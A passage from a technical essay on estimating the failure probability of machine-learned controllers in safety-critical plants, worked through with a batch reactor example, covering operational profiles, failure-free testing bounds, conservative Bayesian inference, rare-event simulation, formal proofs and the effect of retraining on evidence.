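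At an accuracy of 99.99% per decision, the controller averages 3.6 wrong decisions an hour whether or not the errors are independent, but this average barely limits how many dangerous episodes there could be. If the errors are isolated, there are no dangerous episodes. If they always come in unbroken runs of 300, there are 0.012 an hour, or about 105 a year in a reactor that runs continuously.

Pai faces the same problem with an aircraft system that warns pilots when they are about to taxi past a no-entry sign. A network examines 12 camera images, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. The safety target is fewer than 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. Assuming that the images are independent, Pai concludes that the network can miss the sign in 10% of images and still meet the target, because the chance of seven or more misses is then about 0.5 in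 10,000.

But the 12 images show the same sign moments apart. Suppose low sun makes the network miss the sign in all 12 images on one taxi run in ten, and the network makes no other mistakes. It still misses 10% of images, but the system misses 1,000 signs in 10,000 runs, 500 times the target.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. He assumes independence only to set requirements, and insists that developers verify the finished system on realistic sequences. He also argues that the requirements meet the safety target by construction. This is true only because one of the requirements is the target itself, since the limit of 10% per image does not guarantee that the system will meet the target.

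### The batch as the unit

The solution is to count units of operation long enough to contain the whole error. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, note that a probabilistic claim about failure concerns repeated executions, so somebody has to define one execution. Ladkin requires a starting state, a trigger and an outcome. The natural unit for a safety trip is a demand, and for the reactor's controller it is a batch, which runs from when workers fill the vessel until they empty it.

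The failure probability of a learned controller is then the probability that one frozen version of it fails during one operating episode under a stated operational profile. As before, a failure means that the plant passed a safe limit when another action would have prevented it. This definition avoids having to judge which individual decisions were wrong. Pai's method so far covers only yes-or-no answers, whereas a coolant flow can be slightly off without doing harm.

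Converting to hours is now simple:

failures per hour = episodes per hour × probability of failure per episode

With 500 batches a year and a failure probability of 0.0006 per batch, the controller fails an average of 0.3 times a year, or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour. The company needs a figure like this to choose its trip, since each failure places a demand on the trip.

A batch is a good unit only if it starts afresh. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) describes a program's output as a function of every input it has received since it started, so a program with memory can react differently to identical measurements. Engineers can clear a controller's memory between batches, but resetting the vessel is harder. Deposits on the cooling surface carry over from one batch to the next, so a run of bad batches in the month before cleaning is quite likely. The average number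 of failures per year is still 500 times the average failure probability per batch, but the profile has to include the thickness of the deposits.

### The controller changes its own profile

Everything so far has taken the profile as given. That is reasonable for the sign detector, because the signs' positions don't depend on whether the network recognises them. But a controller affects its own inputs. As Ladkin (2024) describes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, an adaptive controller's commands move the actuators, which change the state of the vehicle, and the sensors report the new state to the controller. Similarly, the reactor's temperature at noon depends on how much coolant the controller supplied at 11:59. The probabilities Pr(*x*) in Pai's formula therefore depend on the controller under assessment.

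The effect can be large. Suppose the network gives too little coolant for half of the readings above 95 °C and makes no other errors. Its developers test it on records from experienced operators, who let only one reading in 100,000 go above 95 °C, and find one error in 200,000 readings. In service, the network runs the reactor hotter to finish batches sooner, and 1% of readings are above 95 °C. It makes one error in 200 readings, a thousand times the rate in the test.

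One reply is to define the profile by things the controller can't influence. Let *w* stand for everything that reaches the reactor from outside during a batch, such as the ingredients, the starting temperature, the cooling water and the sensor noise. The indicator 1(*w*) is 1 if the controller and reactor together fail given *w*. The sum then has the same form as before, but it applies to the whole loop instead of the network. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* similarly treats the random seed as one more input for programs that use random numbers.

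This answers the objection in principle, but recorded measurements are no longer enough to determine whether 1(*w*) is 0 or 1. Someone has to run the loop on the real reactor or in a simulator, and simulators are least reliable near runaway.

Some outside conditions also respond to the controller over longer periods. Operators who trust the controller may check the ingredients less carefully. If it handles the special recipe well, the sales department may accept more orders for that recipe. An analyst can include these effects by defining an episode as a year instead of a batch, but one reactor then supplies only one episode a year.

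Wiesbrock addresses a different difficulty, how to write the profile down. Engineers commonly describe a system's operating domain with an ontology, a structured list of the things the system may meet, their attributes and the rules that connect them. An ontology can express that a track is either straight or curved, but not that summer is usually warmer than winter. Wiesbrock adds probabilities by having engineers state how common each option is on its own and describe dependencies as functions. Algorithms then combine these into a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities depend on one another. Testers can draw representative cases from this network. He demonstrates the method on automatic trains.

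For the reactor, the engineers would enter each supplier's share of deliveries, the share of each recipe, and a function linking water temperature to the season. They would have to notice that contamination and warm water may occur together, which in the earlier example more than tripled the failure probability. This is a better basis for testing than old records, particularly because other people can inspect and dispute the assumptions.

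Wiesbrock concentrates on recognition systems but expects the ideas to apply more widely. For a controller, his method could describe the outside conditions *w*, but not how often the mixture reaches 97 °C, because that depends on the controller. The model also includes only the conditions that someone thought to list, and the probabilities of rare conditions are the hardest to estimate.

Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles when the probabilities are uncertain. The earlier controller overheated one ordinary batch in 10,000 and one special-recipe batch in 100. If special recipes make up between 1% and 50% of batches, it would overheat about 2 to 50 batches in every 10,000. A company that can accept 50 failures in 10,000 does not need to know the exact mix.

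Pai relies on a careful definition of the operating domain and wants the surrounding system to stop inputs outside that domain from reaching the network. A sign detector can leave a blurred image unclassified, but a reactor at 97 °C still needs coolant even if that temperature is outside the domain, so something other than the network has to take over.

### The dispute over software failure probabilities

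Many engineers reject this approach for both learned and ordinary software. In 2015, members of a mailing list on system safety argued about it for days. Nick Tudor, of the software-verification company D-RisQ, accepted that the environment is random but maintained that the software is not and therefore has no reliability. Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, offered to speak of "the reliability of a (software, environment) pair" instead. Pai's formula already describes such a pair, so this part of the dispute is mostly about terminology.

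In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) go further and attack the assumption that running a program is a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same probability of success. They describe a program with a counter that works correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another program, which cannot handle 29 February, would run for 35,040 hours without a failure if started on 1 March 2016, then fail on 29 February 2020. They also deny that we can predict how one copy will behave over a million hours by running a million copies for an hour.

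In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) reply that these examples show misuse of statistics. Anyone assessing a program that depends on the date must sample all the dates on which it will run. Ladkin adds that Daniels and Tudor never define a trial, and that resetting the memory before each trial removes the problem with the counter.

Both replies work for ordinary software, where an engineer can see in the code that the date matters. They are weaker for a neural network, because nobody chose the features it responds to and an assessor may not know that the profile should include, say, the age of a catalyst. So the leap-year example is a fair warning that profiles are hard to get right, but it doesn't show that failure probabilities don't exist.

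Jensen (2015), who works on military systems, raised a different objection on the mailing list. He disputed that probability is the only way to calculate with uncertainty, and argued that failures in combat are too irregular and interdependent for ordinary probability models. An enemy looks for the inputs that make a system fail, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future ones. The same is true of sabotage at a chemical plant, so anyone who reports a failure probability for the reactor's controller should state that it excludes deliberate attacks.

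Littlewood's strongest argument is that the public asks how safe a system is, and good engineering practice alone does not answer that. Aviation has largely managed without such an answer for software. According to Daniels and Tudor, the standard DO-178C does not let developers derive failure rates from software levels. They add that no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to this standard or its predecessor failed to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini respond that citing this record is itself a loose statistical argument.

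Daniels and Tudor prefer formal methods, which are used to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Tudor's company sells these methods. They are much less useful than for ordinary software when developers trained a network because they couldn't write a complete specification.

The two sides come closest to agreeing on simple protective systems. Daniels and Tudor concede that the Bernoulli model may suit a software interlock that has no memory. Littlewood and Strigini's best example is the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, which had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Demands on such a system are rare, so one is unlikely to affect the next. Testers eventually showed with high confidence that the system met the requirement.

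A learned controller in a batch reactor is a harder case, because the batches share a vessel and a supplier, so their failures may be related. A controller that runs a distillation column for months without stopping is harder still, because nothing marks where one trial ends and the next begins. An analyst could treat each day as an episode, but would then have to show that one day's failures depend little on what the controller did the day before.

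## Testing, simulation and proof as evidence for a small failure probability

If the reactor's batches are similar enough to count as repeated trials, its frozen controller has a failure probability, and the company can try to estimate it. The trip with a PFD of 0.008 was good enough as long as the temperature reached the limit no more than once in a hundred years. At 500 batches a year, and if nothing else causes overheating, the controller must therefore fail in no more than one batch in 50,000.

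A controller that good rarely fails, so the company cannot measure its failure probability by counting failures. The company has to infer it from batches in which nothing went wrong, or use a model of the plant that engineers can run faster or analyze mathematically.

### The bound from failure-free operation

Suppose dangerous failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of running for *T* hours without one is then e^(−λ*T*). If λ = 3/*T*, this is e⁻³, or about 5%. A controller with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of running that long without a failure, so when a controller does, statisticians say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 3/*T*.

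The company needs about 3 million failure-free hours to claim a failure rate below one in a million per hour. Braband and Schäbe give that many hours as the minimum for SIL 1, and one plant would take 342 years to accumulate them.

The rule also applies to trials. After *n* failure-free batches, the failure probability is below about 3/*n*. One year at the reactor, or 500 batches, gives a bound of 6 in 1,000, and ten years give 6 in 10,000. Showing that the reactor meets the target of one in 50,000 would take 150,000 failure-free batches, or 300 years. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would have to run nearly 60% more batches to support the same claim.

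The 95% is a classical confidence level, which measures how hard the test would have been for a bad system to pass. It is easy to misread as the probability that the claim is true. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes classical confidence from Bayesian confidence, which is the probability that the system is good, given the test and whatever else the assessor knows.

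As with proven-in-use evidence, the test conditions have to match the conditions of use, and somebody has to notice every failure. The batches also have to be independent, but deposits that build up between cleanings can make one batch affect the next.

### The limits of testing

Some requirements are far too strict for such tests to verify. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, mention a processor for urban trains whose probability of failure had to be below 10⁻¹² per hour. Under the 3/*T* rule, verifying this would take 342 million years of failure-free running.

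They preferred to put the question in Bayesian terms. For an assessor who starts in complete ignorance, the probability that a program survives another *t* hours after *t*₀ failure-free hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. Ten failure-free years at the reactor would give a 10/11 (91%) chance of an eleventh.

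An assessor can do better only by starting with stronger beliefs, and for the highest requirements nearly all the confidence has to come from those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the assessor wants an even chance that the system will run for a million hours without failure but can test it for only a thousand. The assessor essentially has to believe the system has that chance before the test begins.

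A good record with earlier products is weaker evidence than engineers might expect. If a development method has met its reliability target in all *n* previous uses, an assessor with no other information should put the probability that the next product meets its target at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the new product falls short. The calculation also assumes that the products are similar, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs.

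Butler and Finelli reached similar conclusions at NASA the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten this to 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive system.

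Debugging does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from six programs whose failure rates fell as programmers removed bugs. For one program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before it was reliable enough, and that testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of them.

The strict requirements are still reasonable, even though nobody can demonstrate by testing alone that a system meets them. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so airlines need failure rates that low.

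The reactor's target is much easier. One failure in a hundred years is about 10⁻⁶ per hour, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. A manufacturer with 300 identical reactors could test for it in a year, but a company with only one reactor couldn't.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers have usually simulated a controller and reviewed its design before they test it, and Bayesian methods can take this knowledge into account. The assessor expresses it as a probability distribution over possible failure probabilities, called a prior, and updates the prior with the test results. But few people can justify every detail of such a distribution. If they choose a convenient one and the test produces no failures, the estimated failure probability may depend mostly on details they had no evidence for.

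Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires the assessor to specify only the parts of the prior they can defend. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a confidence *c*₀ that the failure probability is no higher than some engineering goal *g*. The assessor also states a lower limit on that probability that no such system could beat, since even a car with perfect software can burst a tyre. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and CBI uses the one that gives the least support to the claim being assessed.

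For a test without failures, the worst prior puts all its probability on two values. The share *c*₀ goes on *g* itself, the highest failure probability that still meets the goal. The remaining doubt goes just above *p*, the bound that the assessor wants to claim, because a system that only just misses the claim is the hardest kind of bad system to expose by testing. After *n* failure-free trials, the confidence that the failure probability is below *p* is at least

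*c*₀(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [*c*₀(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − *c*₀)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, and the aim was to show with 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

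If the reactor's engineers are 90% confident that the controller fails in no more than one batch in a million, the formula requires about 39,000 failure-free batches, instead of 150,000, to support a failure probability of one in 50,000. This shortens the testing by more than 200 years, but it would still take 79 years.

The saving depends on whether the 90% figure can be justified. According to Zhao and colleagues, such a figure might come from the history of similar systems, or from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning that engineers can verify by ordinary means. It is difficult to justify for the learned part alone. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, point out that assessors of conventional safety software can sometimes argue that the software may be free of faults. They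 doubt that any machine-learning model for a real application is perfect, because failures are too easy to find.

Under this method, the company also can't claim a figure below the goal *g*, however many failure-free batches it runs, because its stated beliefs don't support a lower one. A failure during the test also greatly increases the amount of testing needed. For a stricter claim about cars, with one fatality on record, CBI required 3.88 billion miles, while a Bayesian calculation that treated all failure probabilities as equally likely beforehand required 1.15 billion.

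Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much the unjustified details of a prior can matter. With the same even-handed prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough to support the claim that a program has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. They then kept only three facts from that prior: the probability it gives to failure probabilities below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The worst prior that fits these facts requires 46,861 failure-free demands. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how the prior spreads probability within each range, which an assessor would seldom have evidence for.

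If the assessor divides the scale into only two ranges, one failure makes the claim impossible to support, however many successes follow. Salako and Muhammad defend this seemingly absurd result. The assessor's beliefs did not rule out a program that fails almost every time, and CBI gives the worst case those beliefs allow.

The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound differs from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues warn that using one in place of the other will make the result too optimistic. Correlation between trials can also make results too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad report that even slight departures from independence can change the results considerably, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adapts CBI to correlated trials.

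A company that can't wait 79 years may expand its use of the controller gradually, for instance by running it at one plant and using a failure-free year there to justify running it at three. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes Bishop and colleagues' argument that such "confidence bootstrapping" is inevitable for self-driving cars, and their CBI method for limiting the risk along the way. The people near the first plant are still exposed to a risk that nobody has shown to be small.

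### Simulating rare failures

Butler and Finelli argued that a system that acts rarely in service may be testable even to very strict limits if testers can exercise it quickly. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their 1.14 million years of testing shrink to 16 months. They thought this irrelevant to flight control, where a computer handles at least ten inputs a second.

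If a simulator runs a batch reactor's controller through a whole batch in one second, the 150,000 batches that would take 300 years at the plant can be run in 42 hours. Three million batches, enough to bound the failure probability at one in a million, take 35 days.

Simulation takes longer when engineers want to estimate a small failure probability than when they only need a bound on it. To estimate it to within about 10%, they need to observe around a hundred failures. If one batch in a million fails, that takes about 100 million runs, or more than three years of computing. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then correcting for this in the estimate.

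Let P(*w*) be the real probability of the outside conditions *w*, and Q(*w*) the probability with which the engineers simulate them. The estimate of the failure probability is

(1/*n*) Σ 1(*w*ᵢ) × P(*w*ᵢ)/Q(*w*ᵢ), summed over the *n* simulated batches

The indicator 1(*w*) again picks out the batches that fail, and each failure counts in proportion to how common its conditions are in reality.

The earlier controller that failed only when a contaminated ingredient met warm cooling water did so in 6 of 10,000 batches. If the engineers simulated 1,000 ordinary batches, they would have a 55% chance of seeing no failures. Suppose they instead simulate contamination in half the batches and warm water in half, independently. About 250 of the 1,000 batches then combine both problems and fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.0006 ÷ 0.25 = 0.0024, so the estimated failure probability is 250 × 0.0024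 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0006, which matches the true value. If the company later switches to a supplier whose deliveries are contaminated twice as often, the engineers can recalculate the weights without new simulations.

The engineers got this result because they knew which conditions were likely to cause failures. Suppose the controller also fails, for some unsuspected reason, in one in 1,000 batches with clean ingredients and cold water. Batches with those conditions make up 70% of production, so the true failure probability is about 0.0013. But they make up only a quarter of the simulated batches, and the engineers have a 78% chance of seeing none of the extra failures. They would then report 0.0006, less than half the true figure, and the estimate would look precise because it was based on 250 failures. If one extra failure did turn up, its weight of 2.8 would raise the estimate to about 0.0034.

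Subset simulation reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones, and engineers don't need to know the dangerous conditions in advance. Suppose they simulate 1,000 batches and 100 of them peak above 86 °C. They make small random changes to the conditions of those 100 batches, keeping the results realistic and discarding any that peak below 86 °C, until they have 1,000 batches above that temperature. If 100 of these exceed 89 °C, the probability of exceeding 89 °C is about 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Six such stages can estimate a probability of one in a million with about 6,000 runs, whereas ordinary simulation would take a million runs, on average, to produce one failure.

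The method works only if batches get gradually closer to failure. Peak temperature is a poor measure of how close a batch came to thermal runaway, because batches may peak at 91 °C or run away completely, with almost nothing in between. The engineers could instead use the smallest gap between the heat removed and the heat released. Either measure could still miss a failure that starts from an apparently safe batch because the network responds strangely to one unusual reading.

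Analysts can also extrapolate directly from near misses. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, describe how to do this for car crashes using extreme value theory. For many kinds of data, the largest value in a big sample follows one family of curves, so analysts can fit one of these curves to how narrowly cars have missed each other and read off the probability of a collision. They have to estimate the curve's parameters, and for the reactor they would also have to assume that temperatures near runaway follow the same pattern as lower ones, which the chemistry gives good reason to doubt.

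In adversarial search, an optimisation program varies the conditions of a simulated batch to make the outcome as bad as possible. It can find failures that random tests would miss for years, and developers can learn a lot from them. But the search doesn't give a failure probability, and if it finds no failures, it may have missed the conditions that cause them.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind combined such a search with importance sampling in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). A well-trained agent fails too rarely for a program to learn what its failures have in common, so they trained the program on the failures of weaker versions of the same agent, used its predictions to choose test situations, and weighted the results as above. On simulated driving and a simulated humanoid, they found failures and estimated failure rates in minutes to hours rather than days. The approach is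 efficient if the finished agent fails in the same sorts of situation as the weaker versions, but it could miss a weakness that appeared only late in training.

He and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "curse of rarity". The rarer dangerous events are, the less one can learn about them from nearly all of the data. Seven years after the DeepMind paper, they still recommend importance sampling to speed up such evaluations.

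### Errors in the simulator

All these methods estimate how often the controller fails in the simulator. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues reported that Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Twenty million miles without a fatality would support an upper bound on the fatality rate of about 14 times the human rate. Ten billion would support a bound of about 1/36 of the human rate, but only if simulated miles were as good evidence as real ones.

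For the reactor, the effect of simulator error takes one line:

real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + *d*

Here *d* is the probability that a batch is safe in the simulator but fails at the plant. If the simulated figure is one in a million, *d* will almost certainly account for most of the result. To bound *d* by experience alone, the company has to run real batches without an unexpected failure. A year of this gives a bound of 3/500, the same as it would have had without a simulator.

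A simulator therefore helps only if the company has other reasons to trust it. Engineers can test the model's physics on every batch by comparing whole temperature curves instead of just outcomes. If simulated peaks have always come within 2 °C of the real ones, they can allow for errors of up to 5 °C by counting every simulated batch above 95 °C as a failure, although the trip acts at 100 °C. But these comparisons come from ordinary batches, where a small error in how much heat the jacket removes changes the peak by only a degree or two. In a hot batch, where the company needs the simulator most, the same error can determine whether the simulator predicts a runaway.

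### Proofs about the control loop

A proof can cover every batch within stated limits, whereas a simulation checks one batch at a time and can always miss a bad one. To write the proof, engineers describe the plant with equations, put bounds on the disturbances, and treat the network, with its weights fixed, as another formula.

One way to prove safety is to calculate reachable sets. The engineers start with a range of conditions, such as temperatures from 70 to 72 °C, and calculate a range that is certain to contain every state the loop can reach a second later. They repeat this until the end of the batch. If the range never includes the trip limit of 100 °C, no permitted batch can reach it.

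The calculated ranges are wider than the real ones. Suppose the temperature lies between 80 and 82 °C, and the network supplies 10 units of coolant at 80 °C and 14 units at 82 °C. The simplest calculation keeps only the two ranges, so it includes the combination of 82 °C and 10 units, which never happens. This overestimate grows at every step, and the calculated range may eventually include 100 °C even though the controller is safe. Engineers can reduce the overestimate by cutting the starting range into small pieces. But cutting each variable's range into 100 slices produces a million pieces for three variables and 10²⁴ for twelve.

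To construct a barrier certificate, engineers look for a boundary between the starting conditions and the dangerous ones, then show that the loop can never cross it. They don't have to follow the batch through time. The simplest candidate for the reactor is a temperature of 90 °C. If the controller supplies enough coolant at 90 °C to remove more heat than the reaction can release, whatever its other readings, the temperature can't rise past that point, however long the batch lasts.

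This simple barrier assumes that the coolant acts at once. If the jacket takes a minute to respond, a fast-warming mixture will overshoot, so the boundary has to be lower when the temperature is rising quickly. Finding a suitable boundary is the hard part, and failing to find one does not prove that the controller is unsafe.

Barriers can also put an upper limit on the probability of failure. Suppose the engineers find a quantity that is never negative, is at least 1 wherever the reactor is in danger, and on average never increases as the batch proceeds, despite random disturbances. The probability of ever reaching danger is then at most the quantity's starting value. If it starts at 0.00002, the controller meets the company's target in the model.

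Probabilistic model checking calculates a probability directly for a model with a finite number of states. Suppose a reactor in the state "normal" becomes "hot" with probability 0.001 each minute, and a hot reactor reaches the limit a minute later with probability 0.01 and otherwise returns to normal. A model checker solves the equations that link these states, which give a probability of about 0.36% that the reactor reaches the limit during a six-hour batch.

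The answer is exact for the model, but the engineers had to supply both probabilities and decide that two states were enough to describe the reactor. A realistic model divides temperature, concentration, deposits and time into many small steps, and each added variable multiplies the number of states. Systems such as self-driving cars interact with many other road users, and He and colleagues consider a complete model of this kind infeasible for them.

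According to Bensalem and colleagues, tools that check how a neural network responds to small changes in its input work only when the network has few neurons or few of its inputs vary, while modern networks often have millions or billions of neurons. The networks in the control problems that researchers use to compare such tools are much smaller. In the annual ARCH competition, whose problems have included a quadrotor with twelve state variables, they typically have a few hundred neurons at most. A reactor controller with three inputs and a small network is within this range, but a vehicle that steers by camera is far outside it.

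The value of a proof also depends on how accurately it describes the plant. Littlewood and Strigini raised two objections to proofs about software. The first is that a person or program may make a mistake in the proof, though they expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly. The second, more fundamental objection is that a proof concerns a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Bensalem and colleagues likewise argue that existing work has not achieved provable guarantees for systems with learned components.

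Suppose the reactor proof assumes that deposits reduce heat transfer by no more than 20%, but the reduction is larger in one batch in 10,000. Even with the proof, the failure probability could then be as high as one in 10,000, five times the company's target. However, an assumption about deposits is much easier to check than a claim about rare failures. The company can measure heat transfer before every batch and clean the jacket when the reduction gets close to 20%. In this respect a proof is more useful than a long test, because the staff can see from its assumptions which conditions they have to maintain.

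### Provable probabilistic safety

He and colleagues want to combine proof and statistics. They argue that complete proofs are out of reach for complicated systems and that simulation without guarantees tends to underestimate risk. Their alternative, provable probabilistic safety, is to prove that the overall failure probability is below a stated limit while accepting that some scenarios will end in failure.

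The engineers choose a set of scenarios, Ω, that is simple enough for a proof, and show that none of them fails. They estimate the risk from everything left out by sampling. If *q* is the probability of a scenario outside Ω, and *k* of *n* sampled scenarios from outside fail, the condition is roughly

*q* × *k*/*n* + sampling error + system-model error + environment-model error < limit

Sampling error arises because *n* is finite. System-model error arises because the simulated machine differs from the real one, and environment-model error arises because the assumed probabilities of scenarios differ from the real ones.

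Suppose Ω contains all reactor batches with clean ingredients, which make up 99.8% of production. The engineers prove that these are safe and simulate 3,000 contaminated batches without a failure. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than one contaminated batch in 1,000 fails, which adds at most 0.002 × 0.001, or two in a million, to the overall failure probability. Without the proof, 3,000 failure-free runs would only show, with the same confidence, that the overall probability is below one in 1,000. Even 300 failure-free contaminated batches would be enough to meet the company's target when combined with the proof.

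This is a large gain, but He and colleagues show in the paper's supplement that leaving out Ω reduces only the sampling error, not the other two errors. For the reactor, those two are the likely problem. The figure of 0.002 for *q* is part of the environment model, so if 1% of batches are really contaminated, the bound is five times too low. Scenarios that nobody imagined are another source of error, since the model gives them a probability of zero. Kaplan and Garrick's extra row is meant to cover such scenarios, but its probability is just as hard to estimate.

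The proof about Ω also depends on a model of the reactor. If real batches with clean ingredients sometimes behave differently from the equations, the engineers will not see this in their samples, because they sample only outside Ω. One unexpected failure in 10,000 clean batches would add 100 in a million to the failure probability, fifty times as much as the part the engineers estimated. The inequality includes this under system-model error, but the engineers still need a number for it. He et al. suggest replacing simulated outcomes with real tests, or using test results to correct the simulator. They acknowledge that real tests are slow and expensive when failures are rare.

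He and colleagues suggest treating sampling error as approximately normal, with a variance proportional to 1/*n*, though they acknowledge that this gives no guaranteed upper limit. If a sample contains no failures, engineers who estimate the variance from it get zero, which wrongly implies that the system never fails, so the 3/*n* rule is safer in that case.

The proposal is a roadmap, and its usefulness depends on whether anyone can bound the two model errors for a real machine. But it shows them as separate terms, which a simulation report with a single failure rate usually doesn't.

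### The methods compared

The table applies each method to the frozen reactor controller, whose target is 0.2 failures in 10,000 batches. Ten years of operation here means 5,000 batches without a failure.

| Method | Output | Main assumptions | Smallest credible figure for the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-free operation | Upper bound at a stated confidence | Unchanged controller and conditions, independent batches, staff notice every failure | 6 in 10,000 after ten years |
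| Conservative Bayesian inference | Lowest confidence that fits the stated beliefs | The same, plus prior beliefs that the assessor can defend | 1.5 in 10,000 after ten years, given 90% prior confidence in one in a million |
| Ordinary simulation | Estimate or bound for the simulated loop | Accurate simulator and operational profile | One in a million in the simulator after 35 days; at the plant, no better than the simulator's error allows |
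| Importance sampling and subset simulation | Estimate from far fewer runs | The same, and the samples reach every important kind of failure | Below one in a million in the simulator; same limit at the plant |
| Adversarial search | Examples of failure | Accurate simulator | None |
| Reachable sets and barrier certificates | Proof for all permitted conditions, or a bound on probability | Correct plant equations, and disturbances that stay within their bounds or follow the assumed probabilities | Zero in the model; at the plant, the probability that an assumption fails |
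| Probabilistic model checking | Exact probability in a finite model | Right states and transition probabilities | No better than the data behind the transition probabilities |
| Provable probabilistic safety | Bound on the overall failure probability | Valid proof inside Ω and known limits on all three errors | Two in a million in the example, before adding the two model errors |

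## How updates and online learning weaken earlier evidence

A failure-free record is evidence about one unchanged system in one unchanging environment. The bound of 3/*T* therefore assumes a constant failure rate. If the rate λ varies over time, the probability of running for *T* hours without a failure becomes

exp(−∫ λ(*t*) d*t*), integrated from 0 to *T*

When a controller is updated during a long run without failures, the run limits only the average failure rate over the whole period. The controller could have been very safe for eleven months and dangerous since the latest update.

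If the reactor company retrains its controller every week, each version runs for only 168 hours. A week without a failure then bounds that version's failure rate at 3/168, or about 0.018 per hour, which is about 1,800 times the upper limit of SIL 1. Counting batches gives equally weak evidence, because the reactor completes only about ten a week. A controller that failed in a quarter of its batches would still have a 6% chance of completing ten without a failure.

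The company could add the weeks together. A year without a failure bounds the average failure rate of the 52 versions at about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, but that bound doesn't cover the 53rd version. To include it, the company has to treat retraining as part of the system and each week as one trial of the retraining process. It can then say with 95% confidence that next week's version has less than a 6% chance of failing during its week. This holds if the weeks are independent and the process itself never changes. But to show a rate of one failure in a hundred years, or 5,200 weeks, the company would need about 15,600 failure-free weeks. That is 300 years, as long as a frozen controller would need, and the company would have to keep the same training program and choose data in the same way throughout.

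When a controller learns after every batch, each version runs only one batch, so the only argument left is the one about the process that produces the versions. That argument is also weaker here, because each version inherits nearly all its parameters from the previous one, so the trials are far from independent.

### Pooling hours from many plants

A manufacturer with 300 identical reactors could test the target of one failure in 50,000 batches in a single year. But if each controller adapts to its own plant, the 300 controllers soon differ, and a combined record of 150,000 failure-free batches gives an upper bound only on their average failure rate.

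Suppose 299 of the controllers never fail and the last one fails in 6 batches out of 1,000. The average failure rate is exactly one in 50,000 batches, and the whole fleet has about a 5% chance of a year without failures, so the pooled test can only just rule this case out. Yet the plant with the faulty controller would average three failures a year. An insurer that covers all 300 plants may reasonably use the fleet average, but people who work at one plant need a figure for their own controller, and their evidence for that figure is the 500 batches it has run.

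Some statistical models pool evidence from systems that are similar but not identical. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes one that analysts have used in the nuclear industry. It treats each system's failure rate as a random draw from a common distribution and uses the records of existing systems to estimate that distribution. The assessor has to start with beliefs about the possible shapes of the distribution, and few people can justify such beliefs. The systems also have to be similar in the ways that matter, which is hard to show for software and even harder for controllers that have become different by adapting to different plants.

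### Replacing a controller with one thought to be better

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think it reasonable to object that IEC 61508's conditions for proven-in-use evidence are too strict. A small change rarely ruins a system, so the old record is still relevant, but it is hard to say how much less relevant it has become. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), however, says that reusing data from earlier versions is probably infeasible for machine learning, because nobody can explain what changed inside the model.

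Littlewood and his co-authors found a way to put a figure on the relevance. The assessor states a confidence *c* that the new system fails no more often than the old one. If the old system's failure probability is known to be *p*, the expected failure probability of the new one is at most

*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × 1

The first term covers the case where the assessor is right and the new system is no worse than the old one. The second covers the case where the assessor is wrong. The stated beliefs then set no limit on how bad the new system is, so in the worst case it fails every time.

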